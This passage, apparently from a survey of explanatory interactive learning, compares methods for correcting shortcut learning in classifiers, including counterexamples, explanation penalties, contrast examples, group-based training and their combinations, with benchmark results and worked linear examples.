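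| Method | Correct mask | Half of the patch | Irrelevant region |
|---|---|---|---|
| counterexamples | +20.0 / +29.4 | +6.7 / +3.4 | +0.3 / −1.2 |
| input gradient penalty | +19.9 / +31.1 | +19.6 / +24.2 | +3.3 / +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +18.5 / +20.3 | +9.5 / +12.4 | −4.2 / +7.9 |
| influence function penalty | +20.2 / +29.3 | +17.2 / +16.0 | −22.1 / −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 / +18.4 | +17.9 / +16.8 | +17.8 / +12.2 |
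| HINT | +17.7 / −0.1 | +17.7 / +21.0 | +4.1 / −3.2 |

When the mask covered half of the patch, counterexamples lost most of their benefit, while the gradient penalty lost much less. The network can keep using the uncovered half because it still reveals the label in every counterexample.

A linear model would not show this difference. If the shared example had two spurious features, the positive point could be at (1, 2, 2) and the negative point at (-1, -2, -2). A counterexample that reverses only the first spurious feature then gives the weights (0.2, 0, 0.4), and a very strong gradient penalty on that feature leads to the same weights. In both cases, the model relies on the second spurious feature instead. The penalty probably did better in Friedrich and colleagues' test because the convolutional network applies the same filters to neighbouring pixels, so a penalty on half of the patch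 may also reduce the response to the other half.

CDEP improved accuracy on the digits almost as much with an irrelevant mask as with a correct one, so the content of the correction can't explain most of the gain. With the influence function penalty, an irrelevant mask sharply reduced average accuracy, and Friedrich and colleagues think that training collapsed into random guessing.

HINT did better on the fashion images with incomplete masks than with complete ones. This suggests that its failure with correct masks was partly due to unstable training or poor settings, not only to rewarding the right region.

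Counterexamples also needed the most corrections of the six methods, whereas a few dozen masks were enough for the gradient penalty to overcome the patch. The size of the training set helps explain this. Fifty counterexamples added to 60,000 images make up less than 0.1% of the data, and the network can fit nearly all the other images with the shortcut. But a penalty can strongly affect training even when it applies to few images. Giving the counterexamples more weight might narrow the difference, but the benchmark did not test this.

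In most of these tests, the correction was active from the start of training. Friedrich and colleagues also trained networks for 50 epochs (passes through the data) without correction and then switched on one of the methods. Counterexamples, the gradient penalty, the Grad-CAM penalty and HINT repaired the network, but CDEP and the influence function penalty did not. With the gradient penalty, accuracy first dropped sharply, because the penalty was suddenly large, and then recovered. A developer who discovers a shortcut late may therefore not have to retrain from scratch, although the researchers showed this only for small networks.

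### Photographs of people

More recently, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on ordinary photographs in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*. They used 1,830 photographs, each showing one person, half labelled male and half female, and treated everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant. They made counterexamples by changing the background, for instance by inverting its colours, and used the outline as a mask for the penalty.

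The best counterexample run raised the overlap between the model's explanation and the person from 0.32 to 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match, while the best penalty run raised it only to 0.36. But the counterexample run also lowered accuracy more, from 74.6% to 66.1%, compared with 72.4% for the penalty run. Another counterexample run raised accuracy to 75.4%, which is about two more correct images in a test set of 257.

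The results also depended on which photographs were given counterexamples. Overlap was highest with five counterexamples for each photograph that the model classified with high confidence. With five for each photograph classified with low confidence, overlap fell to 0.23, below that of the uncorrected model. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the corrected models may have lost some accuracy by ignoring background clues that still worked in the test. The study can't show which method would do better if those clues changed.

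### Comparison with group-based training

Other methods correct shortcuts without using explanations. They divide the data into groups by label and spurious feature, such as benign lesions with a patch and benign lesions without one. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer of a network on groups of equal size. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), several other methods, including DFR, still use validation data with group labels.

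*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared these two methods with three based on explanations: a gradient penalty on an internal direction, projection along that direction, and generated counterexamples. This last method alters each image just enough to change the model's prediction. A teacher then checks whether the image's true label has changed. If it hasn't, the model must have responded to something irrelevant, and the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. Nobody has to mark the shortcut or divide the data into groups.

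The researchers used nine versions of five image datasets, with shortcuts such as the opacity of a watermark, the colour cast of a hospital's microscope images and the size of an ovarian follicle. Eight of the versions had only 800 training images, with eight images in each of the rarest groups. The averages below cover all nine versions, and the methods that need group labels had correct ones.

| Method | Average accuracy across groups | Accuracy on the worst group |
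|---|---|---|
| no correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| projection | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| penalty on a direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| generated counterexamples | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Generated counterexamples had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions. This is the clearest result against Teso and Kersting's conjecture, but the comparison was uneven. The teacher was a model trained on data without the shortcut, which replaced a human expert who would have to judge four altered images for every original. Generating the images also required a diffusion model and more computation than any other method. Bender helped develop the counterexample method.

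The tests also put the group-based methods at a disadvantage. DFR works best with data held out from the original training, but here it reused training images, and in eight of the nine versions it had only 32 of them. Group DRO normally trains a model from scratch, but here it was used to correct one that already relied on the shortcut. Both methods have performed well in earlier studies with hundreds of examples in the rarest groups.

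No method performed best in every test. On one version of the hospital images, generated counterexamples left average accuracy unchanged at 75.4% but reduced accuracy on the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR did best on that version, with an average accuracy of 81.8%.

Delzer and Bender estimated the group labels by clustering the model's explanations, but obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions. With estimated labels, the penalty on a direction scored 68.8% on the follicle images, compared with 79.8% with correct labels and 72.5% without any correction. Settings were also hard to choose because the rarest groups had only two validation images each in most versions.

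Group-based training can't help if no example contradicts the shortcut. In the shared example, the groups with the opposite spurious value are empty, and reweighting the two training points leaves the hard-margin SVM at (0.2, 0.4). Adding counterexamples can fill the empty groups.

### Costs and trade-offs

How the methods rank by computing time depends on the number of counterexamples. In Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark, training on Decoy MNIST took 96 seconds without a correction, 178 with one counterexample per image, 291 with the Grad-CAM penalty, 492 with the input gradient penalty and 1,009 with the influence function penalty. With five counterexamples per image, training would probably take longer than with the input gradient penalty.

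The table compares the four main families using evidence from their original tests and from these head-to-head tests. In a test under a shift, the spurious feature stops predicting the label.

| Family | Access needed | Form of the correction | Main cost | Tested under a shift? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | training data | a marked spurious feature and a way to alter it | a larger training set; many corrections | yes | close to the gradient penalty with complete masks, much weaker with incomplete ones |
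| Contrast examples | training objective | highlighted evidence for the label | about twice the annotation time per document | no | more accurate than an ordinary SVM on film reviews |
| Feature rankings | weights of a linear model | one ordered list of features | an expert who understands the features; several settings to tune | no | more accurate than contrast examples, but with rankings computed from the labels |
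| Penalties on explanations | gradients or internal values of the model | a mask for each example, or a direction inside the network | about 3 to 13 times the training time in the benchmark | yes | input gradients did well with few or incomplete masks; other penalties varied widely |

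## When spurious and relevant features are correlated

If two features are correlated in the training data, a model can shift weight from one to the other without changing its predictions there. Discouraging the use of one feature therefore changes how much the model uses the others. A correction can reduce the model's reliance on a relevant feature along with the spurious one, or increase its reliance on another spurious feature that the correction doesn't target.

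### Penalties that don't single out the spurious feature

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, study this problem in a linear model with three kinds of input:

- known concepts C, which cause the label according to domain knowledge;
- unknown concepts U, which also cause the label but which nobody has identified;
- shortcuts S, which only accompany the label in the training data.

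The label is a weighted sum of C and U plus noise. A pretrained network extracts U and S together, so the modeller can't tell them apart. In bird photographs, for example, a beak might be a known concept (C), while the network's other outputs could describe either the bird (U) or the background (S). The ideal model recovers the true weights of C and U and gives S a weight of zero.

The paper analyses five penalties, or regularisers:

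| Penalty | What it adds to the loss |
|---|---|
| L1 | the sum of the absolute weights on U and S |
| L2 | the sum of the squared weights on U and S |
| EYE ("expert yielded estimates") | a + √(a² + ‖β_C‖²), where a is the L1 penalty and β_C holds the weights on C |
| Causal | each squared weight, divided by the probability that the feature causes the label |
| Causal effect | each squared weight, divided by the feature's estimated effect on the label |

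Hong and colleagues treat the last two as equivalent and test only the causal effect penalty.

In the extreme case, an unknown concept U and a shortcut S are identical in training. If the label equals U, any weights on U and S that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. The L1 penalty is the same for every such pair of nonnegative weights, so it allows the model to put all the weight on S. With no known concepts, the EYE penalty is twice the L1 penalty and has the same problem.

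The L2 penalty, at strength λ, gives each feature a weight of 1/(2 + λ). Raising λ from near zero to 0.5 lowers both weights from 0.5 to 0.4. This reduces the influence of the relevant feature as well as the shortcut, a problem called overregularisation. The causal effect penalty can separate the two features if its effect estimates are right. With estimated effects of 1 for the relevant feature U and 0.001 for the shortcut S, and λ = 0.001, the weights are about 0.998 for U and 0.001 for S. The training data contain no information that separates the two features, so it must come from the estimates.

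An L2 penalty can increase the shortcut's weight. Hong and colleagues state that, in the general case, L1 and EYE can do this but L2 and the causal penalties never do. However, their proof shows only that certain combinations of the weights shrink, not that each weight does. If U and S have a correlation of 0.8 and the label equals U, the exact solution without a penalty gives U and S weights of (1, 0). An L2 penalty with λ = 0.1 changes them to about (0.81, 0.14).

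### Tests of the regularisers

The paper's synthetic label is

Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂.

When the shortcut was a mixture of C₁ and C₂ only, every penalty worked. L1 and L2 don't penalise known concepts, so the model could move weight from the shortcut to those concepts without being penalised.

The second shortcut was S = −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, and only the causal effect penalty worked. The label equals 4C₁ + S, so the shortcut summarises both unknown concepts. With standardised inputs, U₁ and U₂ need weights of 1 and 2, for an L1 penalty of 3. The shortcut can replace them with a single weight of 2.29, so L1 moves all their weight to it. The L2 penalty is lowest when the shortcut supplies about half of U₁ and U₂'s contribution to the label.

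Every penalty except the causal effect penalty also failed on a third shortcut, the label plus random noise. However, the penalty strength was only 0.001, and by the paper's equations the exact solution would barely use this shortcut. Incomplete training may explain these failures.

Another experiment varied the correlation between one unknown concept and the shortcut. The table gives the mean squared error on test data in which the shortcut was random.

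| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

L2 was worse than no penalty when the correlation was 0.15 or higher. This problem didn't show up in the training error, which never exceeded 0.00003. L1 mostly did well here, probably because this shortcut stood in for only one unknown concept, and swapping one weight for another doesn't reduce the L1 penalty.

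Results on real data were mixed. In a version of MNIST, colour matched the label in training, but this relationship was reversed in the test. Raising the penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC by nearly 0.9. AUC is a ranking score for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a gain this large means the original model ranked the test images almost backwards. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, the shortcut was the presence of negation words. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weight on these words but also harmed predictions. In intensive care records, the shortcuts were closely tied to the length of stay that the model had to predict, and were hard to suppress.

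On both MNIST and MultiNLI, L1, L2 and EYE pushed the weights of unknown concepts towards zero, while the shortcut weights still varied. Hong and colleagues suggest that the digit classifier did well anyway because the known concepts were sufficient for the task. These concepts came from a network trained on images with random colours, which someone correcting a real shortcut may not have. The penalties were less effective on the first layer of a neural network, where even a shortcut correlated only with known concepts survived.

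### What changes when a person names the feature

L1, L2 and EYE use information about some of the relevant features, but not about which of the remaining features are spurious. The failures above therefore don't directly apply to masks or counterexamples, which identify the spurious feature. The causal effect penalty is more like masks and counterexamples, because the researchers set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 by hand. Its success shows that the penalty can work when given the correct effect, but not that an algorithm could have estimated that effect from the data.

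The two features in the shared example are also perfectly correlated in training, but a gradient penalty on the second still works because the model can use the first instead. Correlation alone therefore doesn't prevent a correction from working if it targets the right feature.

Removing a feature can reduce accuracy even when it has been correctly identified as spurious. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this for linear models with fewer training examples than features. Suppose the label is 2z₁ + 2z₂, the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. Without s, the smallest weights that fit this example are (2, 0), which ignore z₂. With s, the model gives z₁ and s weights of 1 each. Because s contains αz₂, this implicitly gives z₂ a weight of α. If α is between 0 and 4,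 it is closer than 0 to the true weight of 2, so removing s makes predictions worse whenever z₂ is nonzero.

They found similar effects in a small neural network that predicted from photographs whether celebrities wore lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both.

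Unlabelled data recovered most of the overall loss. The original model labelled additional photographs, and a model without the earrings feature, trained on both these labels and the real ones, reached 83.2%. On a dataset of paired digits, the gap between models with and without the spurious feature also shrank as the training set grew, so the loss matters most when labels are scarce.

### Stand-ins for a corrected feature

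A stand-in is another feature that carries the same information as the spurious feature being corrected. For instance, a mask over the background of a street scene doesn't cover a fire hydrant, which still indicates a city because hydrants appear mainly in city pictures.

The effect appears in the variant of the shared example with two spurious features, where the positive training point is (1, 2, 2). The table gives the scores of three test points that should all be positive.

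| Correction | Weights | (1, −2, 2) | (1, 2, −2) | (1, −2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.11, 0.22, 0.22) | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| first spurious feature | (0.2, 0, 0.4) | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| both spurious features | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Correcting only the first spurious feature nearly doubles the weight of the second. Before the correction, the prediction for the point (1, 2, −2) was correct because the two spurious features happened to cancel out, which let the relevant feature decide the result. After the correction, they no longer cancel out and the prediction is wrong.

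*Peel, Don't Whack* gives an exact rule for this situation. In a maximum-margin linear model, each feature has a salience equal to the square of its size, here 1 for the relevant feature and 4 for each spurious one. A prediction is right if the total salience of the features that support the correct label exceeds that of the features that oppose it, excluding any spurious features that have been corrected. For (1, 2, −2), correcting the spurious feature that supports the correct label reduces the supporting total from 5 to 1 while the opposing total stays at 4, so the prediction becomes wrong.

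The rule implies that correcting another shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group (the combination of label and shortcut values with the lowest accuracy), though it can lower accuracy on other groups. The rule also implies that some shortcuts can remain uncorrected, as long as the relevant feature outweighs all of them combined. These results assume that counterexamples fully randomise each corrected shortcut and never change the relevant feature.

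The paper tested the prediction on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

### Shortcuts that nobody named

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They also found a previously unnoticed shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the test images lowered the accuracy of every model they tested, including a ResNet-50, which fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

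Corrections for other shortcuts did not remove the watermark shortcut. Training on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 percentage points instead of 30. The class has only 50 test images, so that difference is three images. The larger effects come from UrbanCars, the paper's controlled dataset, discussed below.

Shortcuts can hide one another. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes an image test with eight shortcuts, in which randomising one rarely changed a prediction because the other seven outweighed it. A search that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the model's score revealed all eight. Correcting only four of the eight reduced accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on images where only uncorrected shortcuts were misleading.

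*MiMu* (2025) reports a related pattern in training, where the model relied less on a background shortcut when the images also contained a second shortcut, a watermark. Someone who looks for the strongest shortcut may therefore underestimate how much the model could rely on a weaker one once the strongest is corrected.

Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate output layer for each type of edited image. Another classifier estimates which type a new image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. This avoids training one layer on edits that interfere with each other, but someone still has to list the shortcuts and know how to edit them.

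### Group-based training

Group-based training, introduced in the previous section, uses labels for the spurious feature instead of corrections to explanations. Group DRO minimises the largest average loss of any group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. DFR refits only the last layer, using held-out data with equally large groups. It can't help if the earlier layers never learned the relevant feature.

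Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, studied why retraining the last layer sometimes helps even without group labels. They varied the ratio of small to large groups in both stages of training. Retraining generally improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. Methods that seem to work without group labels mostly balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the first model got wrong.

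These methods have the same problem with unnamed shortcuts. In UrbanCars, a model classifies cars as urban or country types. The background and a nearby object each match the car's type in 95% of the training images. The table shows how far accuracy falls, in percentage points, when the background, the object or both are misleading.

| Method | Shortcut labels used in training | Background | Object | Both |
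|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DFR | background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| DFR | both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | none | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When only one shortcut was labeled, both methods reduced reliance on it and increased reliance on the other. The drop when both shortcuts were misleading still shrank, which fits the theory that the worst case improves while other groups can suffer.

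Labelling every shortcut has limits, because each additional two-valued shortcut doubles the number of groups and can leave few examples in some of them. Only 0.25% of the UrbanCars training images have both an unusual background and an unusual object. With four such shortcuts, *Peel, Don't Whack* found worst-group accuracies of 34.4% for Group DRO and 43.6% for DFR, compared with 71.3% for counterexamples. Steinmann and colleagues argue that a definition of spurious correlation should also cover shortcuts that predict the label perfectly, which the usual group-based view leaves out.

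With enough examples in each group, group-based training remains competitive. The same 2026 paper gives these worst-group accuracies for three standard datasets, including CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the shortcut:

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
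| counterexamples, exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | – |
| counterexamples, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

Exact edits beat the group-based methods, but they were possible only because the images had been assembled from separate parts. Counterexamples made with generated edits did worse than DFR on all three datasets. The editing software often left the shortcut in place, and on CelebA the method failed completely. Group labels are currently the better option for a shortcut that is easy to label but hard to edit, such as gender in a photograph of a face.

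The benefit of any correction also depends on how strongly the shortcut predicts the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) varied how many of the examples with the shortcut belonged to the associated class in the training data, then reversed the relationship in the test data. On artificial digit images, corrections brought no substantial gain when this share was 85% or lower. At 95%, most methods improved the AUC by about 5 to 10 percentage points.

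## Combining the methods in one pipeline

Teso and Kersting used counterexamples in CAIPI, but wrote that the algorithm "can accommodate all of" the alternatives: contrast examples, feature rankings and gradient penalties. This is true of CAIPI's loop of querying, explaining and correcting, but less true of its last two steps, which convert a correction into labelled examples and fit the model to them. A gradient penalty can't be expressed as labelled examples, so it has to go into the fitting step, which limits the pipeline to learners whose training one can change. Contrast examples for a linear SVM are a partial exception because their pseudoexamples are ordinary training points, though the SVM must be able to weight them separately.

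### Four modules

Friedrich and colleagues divide the process into four modules.

| Module | Task | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Select | choose the examples to show a person | random, manual, or by the model's uncertainty |
| Explain | show what drove each prediction | LIME, input gradients, Grad-CAM and others |
| Obtain | collect the correction and convert it into a usable form | a mask of irrelevant or relevant features, or a statement about a concept |
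| Revise | change the model | a penalty, a reward or added data |

Select is the easiest module to swap, since any selection strategy works with any correction. Explain depends on the model. Grad-CAM, for instance, needs a convolutional network. Obtain and Revise depend on each other, because a penalty requires feedback on the wrong reasons, a reward requires feedback on the right ones, and a counterexample also requires a rule for altering the feature.

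Penalties and rewards also make Revise depend on Explain, because the explanation is part of the loss. But the explanation shown to the person can differ from the one in the loss, so a pipeline can use one explainer for people and another for training.

### Does the order of explanations matter?

Select also determines the order in which people see good and bad explanations, which could affect their feedback. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 713 participants. Each participant saw blurred photographs of faces, with a box that supposedly showed what a classifier had relied on. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when it made errors.

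In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were correct. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. The average overlap between the participants' boxes and the correct ones was 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75 in the three groups. Order most clearly affected agreement with wrong boxes on difficult images, which was 0.19 in the group that saw most of the errors early and 0.24 in the other two.

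In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions with a supposed model update in between. The classifier's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, and the second session was the same for everyone. The average overlap in the second session was 0.78 in all three groups. Order had no significant effect on agreement, and it didn't affect how much people said they trusted the classifier in either experiment.

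The difficulty of the image mattered much more than the order. In the first experiment, the overlap was 0.88 for easy images and 0.62 for difficult ones, so imprecise masks are probably a bigger problem for a pipeline than an unlucky order. The task was easier than many real corrections, because anyone can recognise a face, while judging whether a feature is spurious can take expertise. Shuffling the examples within a session would be an easy precaution against order effects.

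### Translating one correction

Suppose a user says that the word "Posting" is not evidence of atheism in a particular newsgroup post. A pipeline can translate this correction in several ways, all of which lose some of the information in it.

| Translation | Newsgroup post | Shared example | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | the same post without "Posting", with the same label | w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1 | values of the feature that nobody tried |
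| Mask | a 1 for "Posting" in this post's row | a penalty on w₂² | the effect of large changes |
| Ranking | "Posting" below the relevant words | a reward for w₁ − w₂ | the context, and the judgement that the weight should be zero |

The correction is not enough to build a contrast example, because that requires someone to identify the relevant evidence. If every unmarked feature were treated as relevant, any shortcut the user missed would be too.

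Some translations also work in reverse. Comparing a counterexample with its original shows which features changed, and those features can form a mask. A ranking needs a cut-off to become a mask, because even the lowest-ranked feature may be relevant.

*Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) uses edited examples to supervise the gradient as well. Its edits change the label, for example by reversing the meaning of a sentence. An additional loss aligns the model's input gradient with the difference between the two versions. In the shared example, an edit could turn (1, 2) with label +1 into (−1, 2) with label −1. The difference is (2, 0), so the loss favours weights along (1, 0). As a training point, the edited example adds the constraint w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1, as the counterexample (1, −2) does. But if the edit also changes a spurious feature,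 the gradient loss will train the model to use that feature too.

### Contrast examples inside CAIPI

Teso and Kersting tested one combination on the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. They removed headers and footers, kept only adjectives, adverbs, nouns and verbs, and trained a logistic regression. In each round, the algorithm queried a post whose class was uncertain. Feature selection had marked about a fifth of the words as relevant, and a simulated user flagged any other words that LIME highlighted. The algorithm then applied Zaidan and colleagues' contrast method, adapted to use only the flagged words.

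The adaptation has to reverse the method's logic, because deleting an irrelevant word should leave the model's confidence unchanged. Teso and Kersting do not state the modified constraint. For a linear model, a natural version would be w·(x − v) = 0, where v is the post x without the word. If each feature records whether a word is present, this constraint sets the deleted word's weight to zero.

In tenfold cross-validation, the explanations matched the relevant words better with corrections than without, on both the queried posts and the test posts. This shows that the parts can work together, but it is weak evidence about shortcuts because feature selection typically favours words that predict the label, so the name of a prolific poster could have counted as relevant.

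### Contrast and residue examples together

In *Learning Cause Identifiers from Annotator Rationales*, Abedin, Ng and Khan (2011) combined three uses of rationales. Their task was to identify the causes of aviation incidents, such as fatigue or bad weather, from reports by pilots and other staff. A report could have several of the 14 possible causes. They trained a separate linear SVM for each cause on 1,233 reports with 5,482 rationales, and tested the SVMs on another 1,000.

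They used contrast examples as Zaidan and colleagues had, and added a feature for each rationale that recorded whether the phrase occurred in a report. They also introduced residue examples, which contain only the rationale. If r is a residue example made from a report x that has the cause, the SVM should satisfy

w·x − w·r ≥ μ.

Abedin and colleagues wanted the SVM to learn from the rest of the text because annotators don't mark everything relevant. The full report must therefore score higher than the rationale alone. The table gives the F-scores.

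| Examples added | Without rationale features | With rationale features |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| contrast | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| residue | 49.0 | 45.8 |
| contrast and residue | 47.5 | 49.5 |

Combining all three uses scored 7.3 points higher than the ordinary SVM, but residue examples alone gained 6.8 points. Residue examples raised recall from 36.2% to 72.8% but lowered precision from 50.8% to 36.9%. Their benefit disappeared when Abedin and colleagues added rationale features without contrast examples. The team tuned up to four settings on only 100 reports, which may explain some of these irregularities. They got the highest score, 52.9, when they also deleted or kept several rationales at once and made contrast examples from reports without the cause.

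Residue examples can work against correcting a shortcut. In the shared example, if the rationale is the first feature, the residue example of (1, 2) is (1, 0). The constraint becomes 2w₂ ≥ μ, which sets a minimum weight for the spurious feature. With μ = 1, adding this constraint to the contrast constraint changes the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) and lowers the score of the test point (1, −2) from 1 to 0.

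Abedin and colleagues' error analysis also suggests that some coincidental words remained. In a sample of 100 test reports, their best system assigned a wrong cause 62 times. In 12 of these cases, the most influential feature had no sensible connection with the cause. One example was the word "ability" for a problem with someone's attitude.

### Several explainers at once

Friedrich and colleagues combined penalties on different explanations in 2023 by minimising

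L = L_pred + Σ λᵢLᵢ,

where L_pred is the ordinary loss and each explainer i has its own penalty Lᵢ and strength λᵢ. They also combined penalties with HINT's reward and with counterexamples. The table gives the test accuracy of some pairs on fashion MNIST with decoy patches.

| Pair | Better method alone | Both |
|---|---|---|
| input gradients and influence functions | 89.4% | 89.5% |
| input gradients and Grad-CAM | 89.4% | 86.9% |
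| input gradients and HINT | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| input gradients and counterexamples | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| Grad-CAM and CDEP | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Grad-CAM and counterexamples | 87.7% | 86.4% |

Only two of the 15 combinations tested on these images were more accurate than the best single method in them. There was little room for improvement, because the input gradient penalty alone did as well as training without patches.

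The explanations improved more than the accuracy, which sometimes fell. On Decoy MNIST, adding HINT to the input gradient penalty lowered the wrong-reason score measured with Grad-CAM from 13.3% to 5.3%, but lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 94.4%. The wrong-reason score measured with LIME, which none of the losses used, stayed between 27% and 33% for every combination.

### Altered inputs with a gradient penalty

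Heo and colleagues found a much larger benefit from combining a gradient penalty with altered inputs. For each training example, their method searches for the change to the masked features that most increases the loss, then trains the model to give the original label despite that change. These altered inputs are counterexamples chosen to be difficult for the current model, but finding them requires gradients.

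The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The plant images used for testing have a uniform background.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| altered inputs | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| both | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |

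Heo and colleagues' gradient measurements suggest why the combination worked so well on Decoy MNIST. The penalty weakened the response to the digit as well as to the decoy, while a related method that trains on a range of decoy values left some response to the decoy. Combining that method with the penalty also gave 96.9%. The combination helped less on the skin images and slightly reduced accuracy on the plants.

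Heo and colleagues argue that altered inputs become less effective as the number of irrelevant features grows. They prove this for a linear regression that averages over random changes to D irrelevant features, each equal to the label. If the relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K, its weight is

K/(K + D).

With K = 10, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as the number of irrelevant features rises from 10 to 90. However, this result can't explain why adding a gradient penalty helps. In a linear regression, averaging the squared error over such random changes is equivalent to adding a squared penalty on the masked weights, so a gradient penalty has the same weakness. The gain in the neural network must come from something the linear model leaves out, such as the difficulty of finding the most harmful change.

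The researchers chose the settings for Decoy MNIST using validation images whose decoys pointed to the wrong digit. Without such images, settings that work this well would be harder to find.

### Two corrections in the shared example

In the shared example, adding a correction can leave the weights unchanged. The table combines a gradient penalty of strength λ with either a contrast constraint (w₁ ≥ μ) or a ranking reward of strength C₂, all without slack.

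| Correction | Weights | Score of (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| contrast, μ = 0.6 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| penalty, λ = 3 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0 |
| contrast, μ = 0.6, and penalty, λ = 3 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| contrast, μ = 0.6, and penalty, λ = 15 | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.6 |
| ranking, C₂ = 1/3 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| ranking, C₂ = 1/3, and penalty, λ = 3 | (0.75, 0.125) | 0.5 |

The contrast constraint requires the relevant weight to be at least 0.6. With λ = 3, the penalty alone would raise this weight only to 0.5, so adding it to the constraint changes nothing. With λ = 15, the penalty raises the weight to 0.8 and the constraint has no effect. The stronger correction determines the result, and the penalty is the stronger one when λ is above 5. A ranking reward, however, keeps favouring a larger gap between the weights, so its effect adds to that of the penalty.

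Counterexamples and a gradient penalty can also work better together than separately if the SVM allows slack. With C = 0.1, the test point gets a score of −0.1 from one counterexample (1, −2) alone and a score of 0 from a penalty of λ = 3 alone. Using both gives the weights (0.3, 0.05) and a score of 0.2, which classifies the point correctly. The penalty also limits overcorrection. Three copies of the counterexample gave the spurious feature a weight of −0.2, and adding the penalty moves this weight closer to zero, to −0.05.

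### When a combination helps

A second correction is most useful when it fixes errors that the first one leaves. It did so on Heo and colleagues' version of Decoy MNIST but not on the decoy fashion images.

Incomplete feedback is another reason to combine methods. In the variant of the shared example with two spurious features, correcting only one shifts weight to the other. Combining a strong gradient penalty on the first with a counterexample that reverses the second gives weights close to (1, 0, 0). Applying both corrections to the same spurious feature would leave the other uncorrected.

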